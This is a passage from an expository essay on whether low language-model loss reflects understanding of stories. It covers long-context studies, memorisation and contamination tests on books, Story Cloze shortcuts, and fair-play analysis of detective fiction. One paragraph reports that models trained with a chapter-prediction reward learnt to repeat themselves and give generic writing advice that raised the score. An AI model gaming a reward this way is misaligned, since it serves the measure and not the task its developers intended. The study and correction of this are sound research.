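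When the researchers measured compression on textbooks instead of web pages, the correlation with MMLU strengthened to −0.930. Loss on novels might similarly be a better guide than loss on web pages to how well a model reads novels. But even a correlation of −0.881 leaves about 22% of the variation in scores unexplained, and none of these tests involves reading a whole book. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) also points out that good compression doesn't settle what a model has understood, since a program that makes zip files compresses text too.

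The correlation is compatible with the bound. Making models larger and training them on more text tends to improve many abilities along with the loss. The correlation therefore gives some reason to expect a model with a lower loss to be better at mysteries too, but it doesn't show that a lower loss guarantees this.

### The same loss with different abilities

To separate the effect of loss from other differences between models, researchers need models with the same loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) produced such models using artificial text in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. In one experiment, they generated sentences from a random grammar, so they could calculate the best possible loss. Their models filled in a missing token in the middle of a sentence instead of predicting the next token, but the scoring works the same way.

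The grammar assigns hidden categories to parts of a sentence, like noun phrases and verb phrases in English. Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify these categories from each model's internal states. They compared an ordinary model with one also trained to make its internal states less useful for such tasks. They also tested an imaginary look-up table whose only internal states were the correct probabilities.

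| Model | Loss | Accuracy on hidden category A | Accuracy on hidden category B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training that aimed to spoil the internal states | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table had the lowest possible loss but the worst accuracy. On the same kind of text, larger models did up to 6.9% better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Accuracy also kept rising for a while after the loss stopped falling.

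These results are evidence against the idea that a given loss requires a given degree of understanding, but they also give some support to the view that training produces understanding, because ordinary training organised the network better than the loss required. Liu and colleagues trace this to training's tendency to find flat solutions, in which small changes to the network's numbers hardly affect the loss. In a toy language of matching brackets, they show that a network can restore a missing bracket perfectly either by counting the brackets or by using a large set of random features to memorise the answers. They prove that the flattest solution is to count the brackets.

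If something similar happens with novels, a network might learn to follow the story even though a less general method would predict equally well. The understanding would then come partly from how training searches for a solution, not just from the need for a good score. So far this is only a possibility, since the experiments used simplified text because it wasn't feasible to train models to nearly the best possible loss on real language.

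### Clues that are several chapters back

A model can predict most words from the last few sentences, but the clues in a detective novel may come a hundred pages before the reveal. One way to test whether a model uses wider context is to score only the words that depend on it. The LAMBADA dataset does this on a small scale, with single words that can be predicted only from a broad view of a short passage. Researchers usually report such results as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight words. GPT-3 had a perplexity of about 3 on LAMBADA. OpenAI gave a human perplexity of about 1 to 2, but Shlegeris and colleagues note that it cited no source and think the figure was probably an educated guess.

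Early models made little use of distant text. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) reports that a standard network of the time used about 200 tokens of context. By 2021 some models could take in about 8,000 tokens. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021), Sun, Krishna and colleagues tested one of these, the Routing Transformer, on books published before 1919. They varied how much of the preceding text it received and measured its perplexity on about 220,000 tokens.

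Text more than 2,000 tokens back made almost no difference to the model's predictions overall. It helped with some tokens, especially names and rare words that the model could copy from their last appearance, and it helped more in novels than in textbooks or magazines. The rarer tokens made up 9% of the sample, and increasing the context from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens lowered their perplexity from about 1,200 to 1,180, a reduction of only about 0.02 bits per token. With still more context, their perplexity rose again. The model also used distant text to number chapters, predicting "Chapter V" because "Chapter IV" had appeared 2,300 tokens earlier. Changing the earlier heading to "Chapter V" raised the model's loss on the later heading's "V" by more than 10.

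Sun and colleagues then shuffled the words of the distant text. As long as the nearest 2,000 tokens stayed intact, shuffling up to 6,000 tokens before them had no notable effect on overall perplexity. Shuffled words don't show who gave the cup to whom, so the model can't have got much of the plot from the distant text. *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* (2021) describes 2021 experiments in which O'Connor and Andreas also found that the order of distant sentences contributed little to prediction. Most of the benefit came from the content words and the order of words close to each other.

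In another test, which was closer to predicting what happens next, the model had to pick the real continuation of a passage from six 128-token extracts of the same book. It often chose obviously wrong ones, and context beyond 2,000 tokens didn't help. It also did no better than a simpler version of the model that had a higher loss on individual tokens.

The shuffling and continuation tests are better evidence than the flat perplexity, because the average might barely change even for a reader who uses distant chapters well. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a theorem of Sharan and colleagues that longer and longer context can improve the average prediction only slightly if the earlier text carries limited information about the later text. For example, if the earlier chapters carry 1,000 bits of information about a last chapter of 10,000 tokens, a reader who used them perfectly would improve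 its predictions by an average of only a tenth of a bit per token, even if those 1,000 bits included the whole solution.

### Recent models and long texts

Current models can take in whole novels, so the Routing Transformer's failures don't show what they can do. But averaging over all tokens is still a problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity on short texts predicts performance well on short tasks, but that three studies found no such relationship for long texts. Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation with performance on long tasks when they used LongPPL, a measure that counts only tokens that are sensitive to the context. This amounts to setting f to 1 in the bound, since every token counted is of the relevant kind.

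*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) gives an example of a misleading average, in which a model became much better at predicting a text overall but still couldn't do the sums in it. The researchers tested a technique for stretching a model's context on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, using long arithmetic problems. With a context of 16,384 tokens, the technique lowered overall perplexity from over 100 to 15.38. But perplexity on the digits of the answers was about 16, which is worse than the 10 that comes from guessing evenly among the ten digits.

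*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compares many models and finds at most a slight correlation between loss and ability on long texts, whether the loss comes from pre-training or from later training on long texts.

According to *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), models do worse on longer inputs even when they retrieve all the relevant information. A model might therefore quote the doctor's alibi and the cook's remark about his coat but fail to conclude that the doctor lied. Low loss on the rest of the novel wouldn't reveal this failure.

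### Predicting the next chapter of a new novel

Loss can also serve as a reward for reasoning about a story. For *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) collected 30 novels published in or after 2024, averaging 139,000 tokens. They trained on 22, used four to choose the best version of the model, and tested on 181 chapters from the other four. They left out sequels and books about established characters, such as a famous detective, so that each book contained what a reader needed to know.

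To predict a chapter, the model receives the full previous chapter, a summary of the earlier ones, notes on the three main characters, a sketch of the entire story, and a synopsis of the chapter itself. For one chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, the synopsis includes the sentence "Peter tells Carl that his son is missing." On average, a synopsis is 7.4% as long as its chapter. The model is therefore told roughly what will happen and has to work out the details.

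Gurung and Lapata started with two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model. One copy writes out some reasoning that ends in a detailed plan for the chapter. The other copy never changes, and its job is to give a probability to each token of the chapter that the author really wrote, once with the plan and once without it. The improvement is the percentage by which the plan lowers perplexity:

I = (1 − perplexity with plan / perplexity without plan) × 100

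A plan scores 0 if it improves perplexity by less than 0.05%, 0.5 for an improvement of up to 1%, 0.9 for up to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. The first copy makes 16 attempts at each chapter, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to judge the plans, because the score measures how much each one helps predict the author's chapter.

Predicting the culprit's name affects perplexity more over a single chapter than over a whole book. Suppose a plan only raises the probability of the right name from 1/8 to 0.9. In a test chapter of average length, about 2,960 tokens, this would lower perplexity by roughly 0.07%, just enough to earn a score of 0.5. Over a 130,000-token novel, the same improvement would lower perplexity by only 0.0015%.

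Training roughly doubled the improvement for science fiction and fantasy and more than tripled it for romance. For historical fiction, the untrained model's plans made the true chapter less probable, and training reversed this.

| Genre | Average improvement with untrained reasoning | Average improvement with trained reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68% | 1.68% |
| Fantasy | 0.50% | 1.11% |
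| Romance | 0.27% | 0.91% |
| Historical | −0.33% | 0.60% |

An improvement of 1.68% saves about 0.024 bits per token, or roughly 72 bits over an average test chapter, which is as much as naming 25 culprits would save. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, gained much less. Even after training, its plans still made the true chapters slightly less probable in every genre except science fiction.

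Gurung and Lapata also had the unchanged copy write its own chapters from the plans, and asked people who work in creative writing to compare them. The judges' choices implied a 76.5% chance that they would prefer a chapter based on trained reasoning to one written without any reasoning. The figure was 81.2% for creativity, but only 52.9% for plot and 46.7% for characters. Each figure rests on just 20 comparisons, so the differences are uncertain. The judges' preferences correlated only moderately (0.33) with the improvement in perplexity. They are little evidence that the plans that predicted the real chapters better came from a better grasp of the plot.

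Some of the improvement may come from repeating useful details. Before training, 60.7% of the three-word sequences in the model's reasoning did not appear in the material it had received, compared with 29.8% after training. In one example, the trained model's reasoning improved perplexity by 2.58% even though it repeatedly included the unfilled placeholder "Source A says X". The copy of the model that scores the chapter always has the synopsis and the other material, so a plan has to add something to earn a reward. But a plan may be able to do that by picking out the relevant facts and putting them together, without inferring anything new.

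The experiment also didn't test endings. Gurung and Lapata removed the first two and last two chapters of every book, because these are often prologues and epilogues and leave too little to reason about. Since the synopsis gave the model each chapter's main events, the results show how reasoning can make a chapter's wording more predictable, but not whether the model could have predicted those events.

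In a follow-up, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, report a problem with the original reward. Models learnt to repeat themselves and to give general writing advice, for example that the chapter is interesting, instead of making specific plans. Advice like this could make many chapters more probable, whatever happens in them. The researchers therefore changed the reward to subtract part of the improvement that the same plan brings to a randomly chosen chapter of another book:

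R = I(true chapter) − γ · I(random chapter)

The number γ sets how much the random chapter counts. With the new reward, the final plans became much less repetitive, with the proportion of distinct words rising from 0.046 to 0.136. The untrained model scored 0.067 on the new measure and the trained model 0.666. Part of the trained model's improvement was therefore specific to the right chapter, and general advice can't explain that part. However, the model still had the synopsis, so a plan could be specific by elaborating on events the synopsis had given away.

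## Whether the book was really unseen

Gurung and Lapata chose novels from 2024 or later, which makes it less likely that the model was trained on them but doesn't rule it out. A book is unseen only if the training data contained neither its text nor a summary or close copy of it. If the data included any of these, even one review that gives away the ending, the model can name the culprit without using the clues, and a correct answer doesn't show that it understood the book.

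Even a modest chance of a leak weakens the evidence. Suppose a mystery has eight suspects, and a model that follows the story always names the right one, while a model that doesn't has to guess. The first model is eight times as likely to be right. If there is a 20% chance that the training data revealed the ending, the second model is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.3, and the ratio falls to about 3.3. If the leaks are independent, testing ten such books raises the ratio to about 170,000. But if all ten come from one website, and there is a 20% chance that the developers copied the whole site into the training data, the ratio can't exceed 5, however many books from the site the tester adds.

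### Filling in a missing name

*Speak, Memory* (Chang et al., 2023) introduced the name cloze, an early check of whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already seen a book. The tester takes a passage of 40 to 60 tokens that contains exactly one name, blanks out the name and asks the model to fill it in. Because the passage contains no other names, a reader who knows English but not the book should find the blank nearly impossible to fill. The check needs only the model's answers, which mattered because OpenAI didn't share word probabilities for these models at the time.

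A correct answer in a name cloze suggests that the model remembers the book, because it is given only a few lines. Sutskever's detective novel also ends with a missing name, but by then the model has been given every clue, so naming the right person suggests that it used them.

Scores depend heavily on how well known a book is. *OWL* (2025), which applies the name cloze and a related test to world literature, reports high recall for *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men*, and almost none for less prominent works or for translations the models hadn't seen. Famous classics are therefore useless for testing whether a model can work out an ending. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model that doesn't recognize the wording of a new translation may still know the ending.

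A single name is also a very short match, and a model can sometimes guess it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) criticise *Speak, Memory* and several later studies for relying on short matches without trying the same test on text the model can't have seen. They gave OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in that data and checked whether it continued with exactly the next ten. It did so for 7.54% of them. It also did so for about 1.8% of passages from entries dated after the training data ended, so roughly a quarter of what looked like memory was just predictable text. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens instead of ten, the figures were 0.74% and 0.02%.

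### Scoring every passage of a book

Researchers who can run a model can measure its probabilities directly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models. They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to the other 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book, which comes to about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

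A passage counted as memorised if the product of its 50 token probabilities was at least 0.1%, or at most about 10 bits in total. At the 3 bits per token assumed earlier for a novel, 50 tokens would take 150 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 10^45.

The table shows what share of each of two books lies in passages that reach a given probability. All three models were trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes both.

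| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
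| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. For most of the 200 books, though, less than 2% of the text reached even the 0.1% threshold. Only about 0.6% of passages chosen at random from the whole Books3 collection counted as memorised by this model, but that average hides the differences between books.

If Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted the end of this Harry Potter book, that would not be evidence of understanding. *Sandman Slim* is harder to judge because the model was trained on it but can reproduce almost none of it. Anyone who tested only for memorised text might conclude that the book was unseen. These measurements don't show whether the model learned how the story ends.

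Cooper, Lemley and colleagues checked their method on books from 2025, which Llama 3.1 couldn't have read. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage had a probability as high as 10^−15, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Ahmed and colleagues report in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) that commercial models can also reproduce text from famous novels.

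### Pairing an old book with a new one

Some prose is easier to predict because the author has a recognisable style or the hero has appeared in earlier books. To control for this, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired each of four books from Books3 with a book by the same author published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. The two Dan Brown novels belong to one series, as do the two by Suzanne Collins, so these pairs also share characters and plot elements.

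They scored every passage of both books, again by how well the model predicted 50 tokens from the 50 before them. The highest score in the later book, rounded up to a power of ten, shows how well the model can predict this author's prose without having memorised it. A passage of the older book counts as memorised only if it scores higher. The results are for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Author | Book in the training data | Later book | Score to beat | Share of older book memorised |
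|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Brown | *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^−21 | 68.5% |
| Suzanne Collins | *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^−27 | 53.3% |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates | *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^−24 | 31.3% |
| Joseph Finder | *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^−24 | Almost none |

Each later book's best passage sets the score to beat, so the later book's own share is zero by design. The finding is how much of the older book exceeds that score, which for Brown is equivalent to about 1.4 bits per token. Memorisation explains why passages covering two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* beat every passage in *The Secret of Secrets*. Knowing Brown's style and his series doesn't explain it, because that should help the model with both novels. The shares for Brown, Collins and Coates were still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4% when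 the score to beat was 100,000 times higher, so the result doesn't depend on borderline cases.

A tester who had the model continue passages and looked for matches would miss most of this memory. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* lies in passages that the model has a 95% chance of reproducing word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts for the same chance. A chatbot's failure to recite a novel is therefore poor evidence that it wasn't trained on that novel.

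The more sensitive method doesn't settle whether a book was unseen either. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, but only one of its passages scored higher than the highest-scoring passage in *The Oligarch's Daughter*. If nobody had known what was in Books3, the two thrillers would have looked equally unlikely to have been in the training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence that a text was in the training data, but don't treat a low score as evidence of its absence.

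Exact matching also misses passages that a model remembers with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, and about a 36% chance of producing either the exact text or one of two slightly different versions. For some other passages, the chance of an exact match was zero, but the chance of a near match was over 85%.

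### Why a later publication date isn't proof

A model's cutoff, the date its training data ends, can be uncertain. The 2025 study of 200 books gives July 2024 for Llama 3.1, while the study of paired books gives December 2023. A novel published in spring 2024 would be newer than the December cutoff but not the July one. A chatbot that can search the web during the test can look up the ending, whatever its cutoff.

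A book's contents can also circulate before publication. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested OpenAI models on technical books from O'Reilly Media, the publisher that Tim O'Reilly runs. They showed a model a paragraph from a book alongside three paraphrases written by another model, and asked it to pick the original. They repeated this with the four versions in all 24 orders to cancel out any preference for a position.

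Guessing would identify the author's wording 25% of the time. On books published after each model's cutoff, GPT-3.5 Turbo identified it 31% of the time and GPT-4o 78%, so a strong model can often tell an author's wording from a paraphrase without having read the book. Rosenblat and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4o's scores on books from before and after its cutoff. For text behind the publisher's paywall, a randomly chosen earlier book had about an 82% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen later one, where 50% would mean no difference. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 96%, partly because there were only five later books.

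Two of those five were not entirely new. GPT-4o's cutoff was October 2023, and the publisher sells draft chapters of some unfinished books. *Building Green Software* came out in March 2024, but part of it had been available since July 2023. Nine of the sixteen chapters of *Deciphering Data Architectures*, dated February 2024, were online by September 2023. GPT-4o picked out the original paragraphs of *Building Green Software* as often as it did for books it had probably trained on. Rosenblat and colleagues discovered the problem only because some of the later books gave suspicious results when the team tried false cutoff dates. Novels can also circulate before publication, through advance copies, magazine extracts or chapters the author posts online. An early review may give away more of the plot than an extract does.

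New books also contain old text. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and includes lines from *The Hunger Games*. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues had to find and remove such passages before using the book as a comparison, because a single famous quotation could have raised the score to beat to nearly 1. Twelve of their 5,000 supposedly new Wikipedia passages also contained text from before the cutoff. When a model has to predict the end of a mystery, a quoted poem matters little unless it is a clue, but a reused plot could give away the solution.

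### Knowing the words, the plot or the series

All these methods test whether a model remembers an author's wording, which is different from knowing what happens. A model might be able to recite the middle of a novel without knowing who the murderer is. For a test of endings, the greater danger is a model that knows the plot but not the wording. Suppose a review of Mara's story says that a woman dies of the poison she meant for her brother. The review shares no long run of words with the story, so a model that had read only the review would give the story's sentences no unusual probability, even though it could name the poisoner.

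A tester can check for prior knowledge of the plot by giving the model the title, the author and a list of characters, and asking how the story ends. If the model repeatedly gives specific, correct details that it couldn't have guessed, it was probably trained on some account of the plot. A wrong answer is less conclusive, because knowledge of the plot might show up only after the model has been given several chapters. In the 2025 study, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced more of *We Were Eight Years in Power* when it received longer stretches of the preceding text, up to 800 tokens. Changing the characters' names can make it harder for the model to connect the book with a summary from its training data, though a distinctive plot may still be enough to identify it.

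A model can also predict the ending of a new book from older books in the same series. *Sunrise on the Reaping* tells how Haymitch Abernathy competes in the Hunger Games as a teenager. Collins had already revealed in *Catching Fire* (2009) that he wins and how he does it. A model trained on the earlier novel could predict this without any text from the new one. Gurung and Lapata left out sequels and books about established characters, which reduces this risk. But a model can still use the genre's formulas to help predict an ending, even when every character is new.

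### Safeguards from weakest to strongest

A tester who uses a published book can combine the first four safeguards in this table.

| Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Choose a book that came out after the cutoff, and turn off web search | Drafts, extracts and reviews from before the cutoff; a mistaken cutoff date; plots from earlier books in the series |
| Also search for early versions, reviews and related books | Copies that the search misses or that are no longer online |
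| Also compare the model's probabilities for the book with those for a similar text it can't have seen | Text that the model read but didn't memorise; summaries in other words |
| Also ask for the ending without supplying the chapters | Knowledge that appears only when the model reads the chapters |
| Write a new story for the test and keep it private | Familiar plots and formulas; leaks after the first use |

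A private story is the strongest safeguard because no text, summary or review of it exists for developers to collect. This protection lasts only while the story stays private, and sending it to a commercial chatbot gives the company a copy that could end up in later training data. A tester can avoid this by running a model on their own computer, or can use each story for only one round of tests. It is also better for the author to invent the plot without a chatbot, because a model may easily predict a twist that it or a similar model suggested. A story written for a test is likely to be much shorter than a novel, so a model that predicts its ending may still lose track of clues spread over several hundred pages.

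## Guessing an ending without following the story, and following it without guessing

A model tested on a new, private story can't have memorized the ending, but it may still guess the ending correctly without following what happens. A person can also follow every page of a detective novel and name the wrong culprit, because detective novelists try to mislead their readers.

### Choosing an ending by its style

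In 2016 Nasrin Mostafazadeh and colleagues introduced the Story Cloze Test to check whether a program understands simple stories. The program reads four sentences and chooses between two possible fifth sentences. In one example, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses he was trying to make her like him more. In the right ending, she finds this charming and gives him a second chance. The wrong ending is "John was happy about being rejected."

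The designers tried to prevent shortcuts by having the same person write both endings to a story, so differences between writers couldn't reveal the answer, and by requiring each ending to make sense by itself. Nine simple programs scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people scored 100%. It looked as if a program would have to understand the stories to do well.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a classifier to choose between endings without the first four sentences of each story. It used only the length of each ending, short runs of characters, and short runs of words in which labels such as "noun" and "verb" replaced most of the content. It chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best system then available.

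The classifier worked because people write differently when they have to produce an ending that doesn't fit. Their wrong endings were slightly shorter than their right ones, used fewer pronouns and contained more negative words, such as "hates", differences that can be detected without knowing what happened to John.

Schwartz and colleagues also trained a small language model on about 100,000 stories and gave it the first four sentences of each test story. The ending it rated more probable was the right one only 55% of the time. Accuracy rose to 67.7% when they divided each ending's probability by the probability the model gave it without the story. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is how many fewer bits the ending takes to encode once the model has read the story. Dividing removes much of the effect of how common an ending's wording is, but the model still did worse than the classifier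 that ignored the story.

Even systems that read the story didn't always benefit from reading all of it. Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018) report in *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* that their network did better when it read only the last of the story's four sentences than when it read all four.

### The corrected test

Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, found more giveaways in the endings. For example, the word "pizza" was common in wrong endings, perhaps because writers swapped an object in the right ending for the first common thing they thought of. For a new version of the test, they collected new five-sentence stories and asked other people to change the last sentence so that the story no longer made sense. These people had to stay within three words of the original sentence's length and couldn't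 simply insert "not". Three checkers had to agree on every pair of endings.

| | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% |
| Best system on the original test | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Classifier that saw only the endings | 71.5% | 64.4% |

The best system on the original test tracked sequences of events, changes of mood and consistency of topic, which sounds much more like comprehension than counting pronouns does. On the corrected test, it did worse than a classifier given only the endings. Sharma and colleagues concluded that it too had relied on giveaways in the endings. The endings-only classifier still beat chance by 14 points, so their corrections hadn't removed every pattern.

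Shortcuts like these make a perfect score weaker evidence of understanding. A program that understands every story is about 1,000 times as likely as a coin-tosser to get ten questions right in a row. If the questions are independent, it is only about 25 times as likely to do so as a classifier that is right 72.4% of the time, and about 80 times as likely as one that is right 64.4% of the time.

A published novel has only one ending, so this giveaway can't help a model that has to name the culprit in its own words. It could help if a tester wrote three false solutions to make a multiple-choice question. Mysteries also have their own patterns, which readers can exploit without paying attention to the clues.

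### Readers who trust the clues and readers who weigh them

Under detective fiction's rule of fair play, the clues must let a careful reader find the culprit while misleading a less careful one. Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026) formalize this rule mathematically in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*. They treat a reader as anything that assigns each suspect a probability of guilt after every paragraph, and they compare several kinds of reader.

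| Reader | What the reader relies on | Probability of the true culprit before the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Gullible | The clues, taken at face value | Falls as suspicion settles on an innocent person |
| Brilliant | The clues, used as well as possible | Rises |
| Know-it-all | The whole text and complete knowledge of how such stories come about | Rises, perhaps further |
| Actual | The text and this person's experience of other stories | Lies between the gullible and know-it-all readers' |

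The gullible reader, who resembles Watson, and the brilliant reader, who resembles Holmes, both reason only from what a detective inside the story could know. Actual readers can also use evidence from outside the story, such as noticing that only ten pages are left.

Knowledge of the genre can help a reader interpret a clue, such as the turned tray in Mara's story. But a reader who knows that the obvious suspect is rarely guilty can also guess the ending without using the clues.

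### *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*

Wagner and colleagues use Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926) as their running example. Dr James Sheppard, Ackroyd's physician and neighbour, narrates the story and helps Hercule Poirot investigate the murder. Suspicion falls on Ackroyd's stepson, Ralph Paton, who needs money and disappears after the killing. Poirot finally shows that Sheppard is the killer and used a dictaphone to fake an alibi.

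The gullible reader accepts the alibi, suspects Paton more after learning of his secret marriage, and believes Sheppard's assurance that he has left nothing out. The brilliant reader notices that somebody moved a chair and connects this with the need to hide the machine. This reader also uses the marriage to clear Paton, and notices that Sheppard's assurance doesn't include a denial of guilt.

Suppose there are four suspects, including Sheppard, and each starts with a probability of 1/4. A program that has seen only the list of suspects keeps those probabilities, so its loss on Sheppard's name is 2 bits. Just before the reveal, a brilliant reader gives him 0.9, for a loss of about 0.15 bits, while a fooled reader gives him 1/16, for a loss of 4 bits. So a reader who could recount every chapter may predict the name worse than a program that has seen none of the text.

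These probabilities are invented, and the curves that Wagner and colleagues draw for the novel are also illustrations, not measurements. Their framework assumes that the culprit is on a list of suspects known from early on. Including the narrator on that list would reveal that the narrator could be the culprit, which Christie took care to hide.

### Surprise, coherence and the gap between readers

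A good solution should be surprising and should also make sense of the clues. The main theorem in Wagner and colleagues says how far the two qualities can coexist. At a given point in a story, let p*(y) be the know-it-all reader's probability that suspect y is guilty, and p(y) another reader's. The second reader's expected loss on the culprit's identity is

U = −Σ p*(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the suspects, and the theorem uses the average of U over all the stories the author might have written. With n suspects and no clues, every reader starts at log₂ n bits, which is 2 bits for four suspects.

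Let K, the coherence, be the amount by which the clues have lowered the brilliant reader's U. Let G be the amount by which another reader's U exceeds the brilliant reader's. A reader is strongly surprised if the story has pushed U above log₂ n, so that the reader is further from the truth than someone who knows nothing. If δ is the size of that excess, then

δ + K ≤ G

By the definition of K, the brilliant reader is at log₂ n − K, and the other reader is G higher, at log₂ n − K + G. If the other reader is strongly surprised by δ, they must be at log₂ n + δ or above. So log₂ n + δ ≤ log₂ n − K + G, which simplifies to K + δ ≤ G.

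In the Ackroyd example, suppose the know-it-all reader is certain of Sheppard's guilt. The clues have brought the brilliant reader from 2 bits down to 0.15, so K is 1.85. The fooled reader has gone from 2 bits up to 4, so δ is 2. The gap between the brilliant reader and the fooled reader is 3.85 bits, the sum of K and δ.

A reader who uses the clues as well as the brilliant reader has a gap of zero. Such a reader can't be strongly surprised unless K is negative, which would mean that the clues had led even the brilliant reader away from the truth. A fair mystery isn't supposed to do that. The theorem concerns averages, so a good reader can still be unlucky. Among suspects correctly judged 90% likely to be guilty, one in ten will be innocent.

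The theorem also suggests that fair play is harder in a novel than in a short story. As useful clues accumulate, K grows, and the author needs a wider gap between readers to keep the solution surprising. Otherwise the author has to reveal very little, which makes the investigation seem to make no progress.

### What changes after the reveal

Many readers say Christie's solution both astonished them and made perfect sense. Wagner and colleagues explain this by supposing that the same person reads in two ways. Before learning the ending, the reader takes much of the story at face value. After learning who the culprit is, the reader goes back over the clues and interprets them almost as the brilliant reader would. The hindsight gap is how much more the reader gets from the clues the second time than the first.

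An experiment by Sava-Segal et al. (2025) relied on the same kind of shift. People listened twice to a recorded story with a twist in the middle that dramatically changed how they interpreted it. The second time, they heard the same words already knowing the twist.

Hindsight improves comprehension. The reader of *Ackroyd* now sees why the chair moved and what Sheppard was evading. A test that asks only for the culprit in advance would miss this improvement, because it ends before the reader revises anything. But the theorem is only a partial excuse for a reader who suspected Paton. If the clues were sufficient, that reader failed to draw a conclusion that the text supported, and so partly misunderstood the story.

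People can also overestimate what they have grasped, because hindsight bias can make an outcome seem predictable even when nothing pointed to it. Wagner and colleagues call the result "faux fair play". The critic Marty Roth argues that fair play is always an illusion because the writer has fixed the outcome beforehand. Wagner and colleagues respond by measuring how well readers predict the outcome before the reveal, rather than how fair the story felt afterwards.

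### Christie against Conan Doyle

For real stories, Wagner and colleagues used accuracy, a simpler score than bits, because a reader who gives the culprit a probability of zero has an infinite loss in bits. They divided each story into about 25 passages and measured accuracy as the share of passages after which a reader's top suspect was the true culprit. The surprise score is 1 minus the gullible reader's accuracy. The fair-play score is a more capable reader's accuracy minus the gullible reader's.

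OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini played the gullible reader, with instructions to treat the events as real, ignore the writer's interests and give the most likely truth even if it was boring. The actual readers were twenty people, who each read some of the stories and chose among four suspects after every passage. The stories came from *Poirot Investigates* and *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*.

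| | Christie's Poirot | Conan Doyle's Holmes |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise score, all stories tested | 0.642 (10 stories) | 0.342 (9 stories) |
| Surprise score, stories that people also read | 0.664 (5 stories) | 0.315 (6 stories) |
| People's accuracy | 0.661 | 0.751 |
| Fair-play score, people against the gullible reader | 0.325 | 0.067 |

People named the culprit more often in the Holmes stories than in the Poirot stories, but the gullible reader did nearly as well as they did on Holmes, so careful reading brought little advantage. In the Poirot stories, people did much better than the gullible reader. People's advantage was less than one passage's worth in three of the six Holmes stories and in none of the five Poirot stories. This fits the critics' view that Conan Doyle cared more about how someone committed a crime than about who did it.

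The participants also rated each story's coherence from 1 to 5. The Poirot stories averaged 4.51 and the Holmes stories 4.21, although people were wrong about the culprit more often in the Poirot stories. If a wrong guess usually meant that a reader hadn't followed the story, we would expect the Poirot stories to be rated lower. But coherence ratings don't test comprehension, and eleven stories is a very small sample.

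The stories' fame is a bigger problem, because o3-mini's training data very probably included the plots. Both collections are about a century old or older, and Project Gutenberg offers the Holmes stories free. Wagner and colleagues describe no check for this. A model that remembered a solution might name the culprit early, which would lower the surprise score. If o3-mini remembered Holmes better than Poirot, memory alone could have produced a difference in the direction they found. The instruction to treat the events as real may have kept the model from using what it remembered, but we can't tell from the scores whether it did. Some of the twenty people may have known the stories too.

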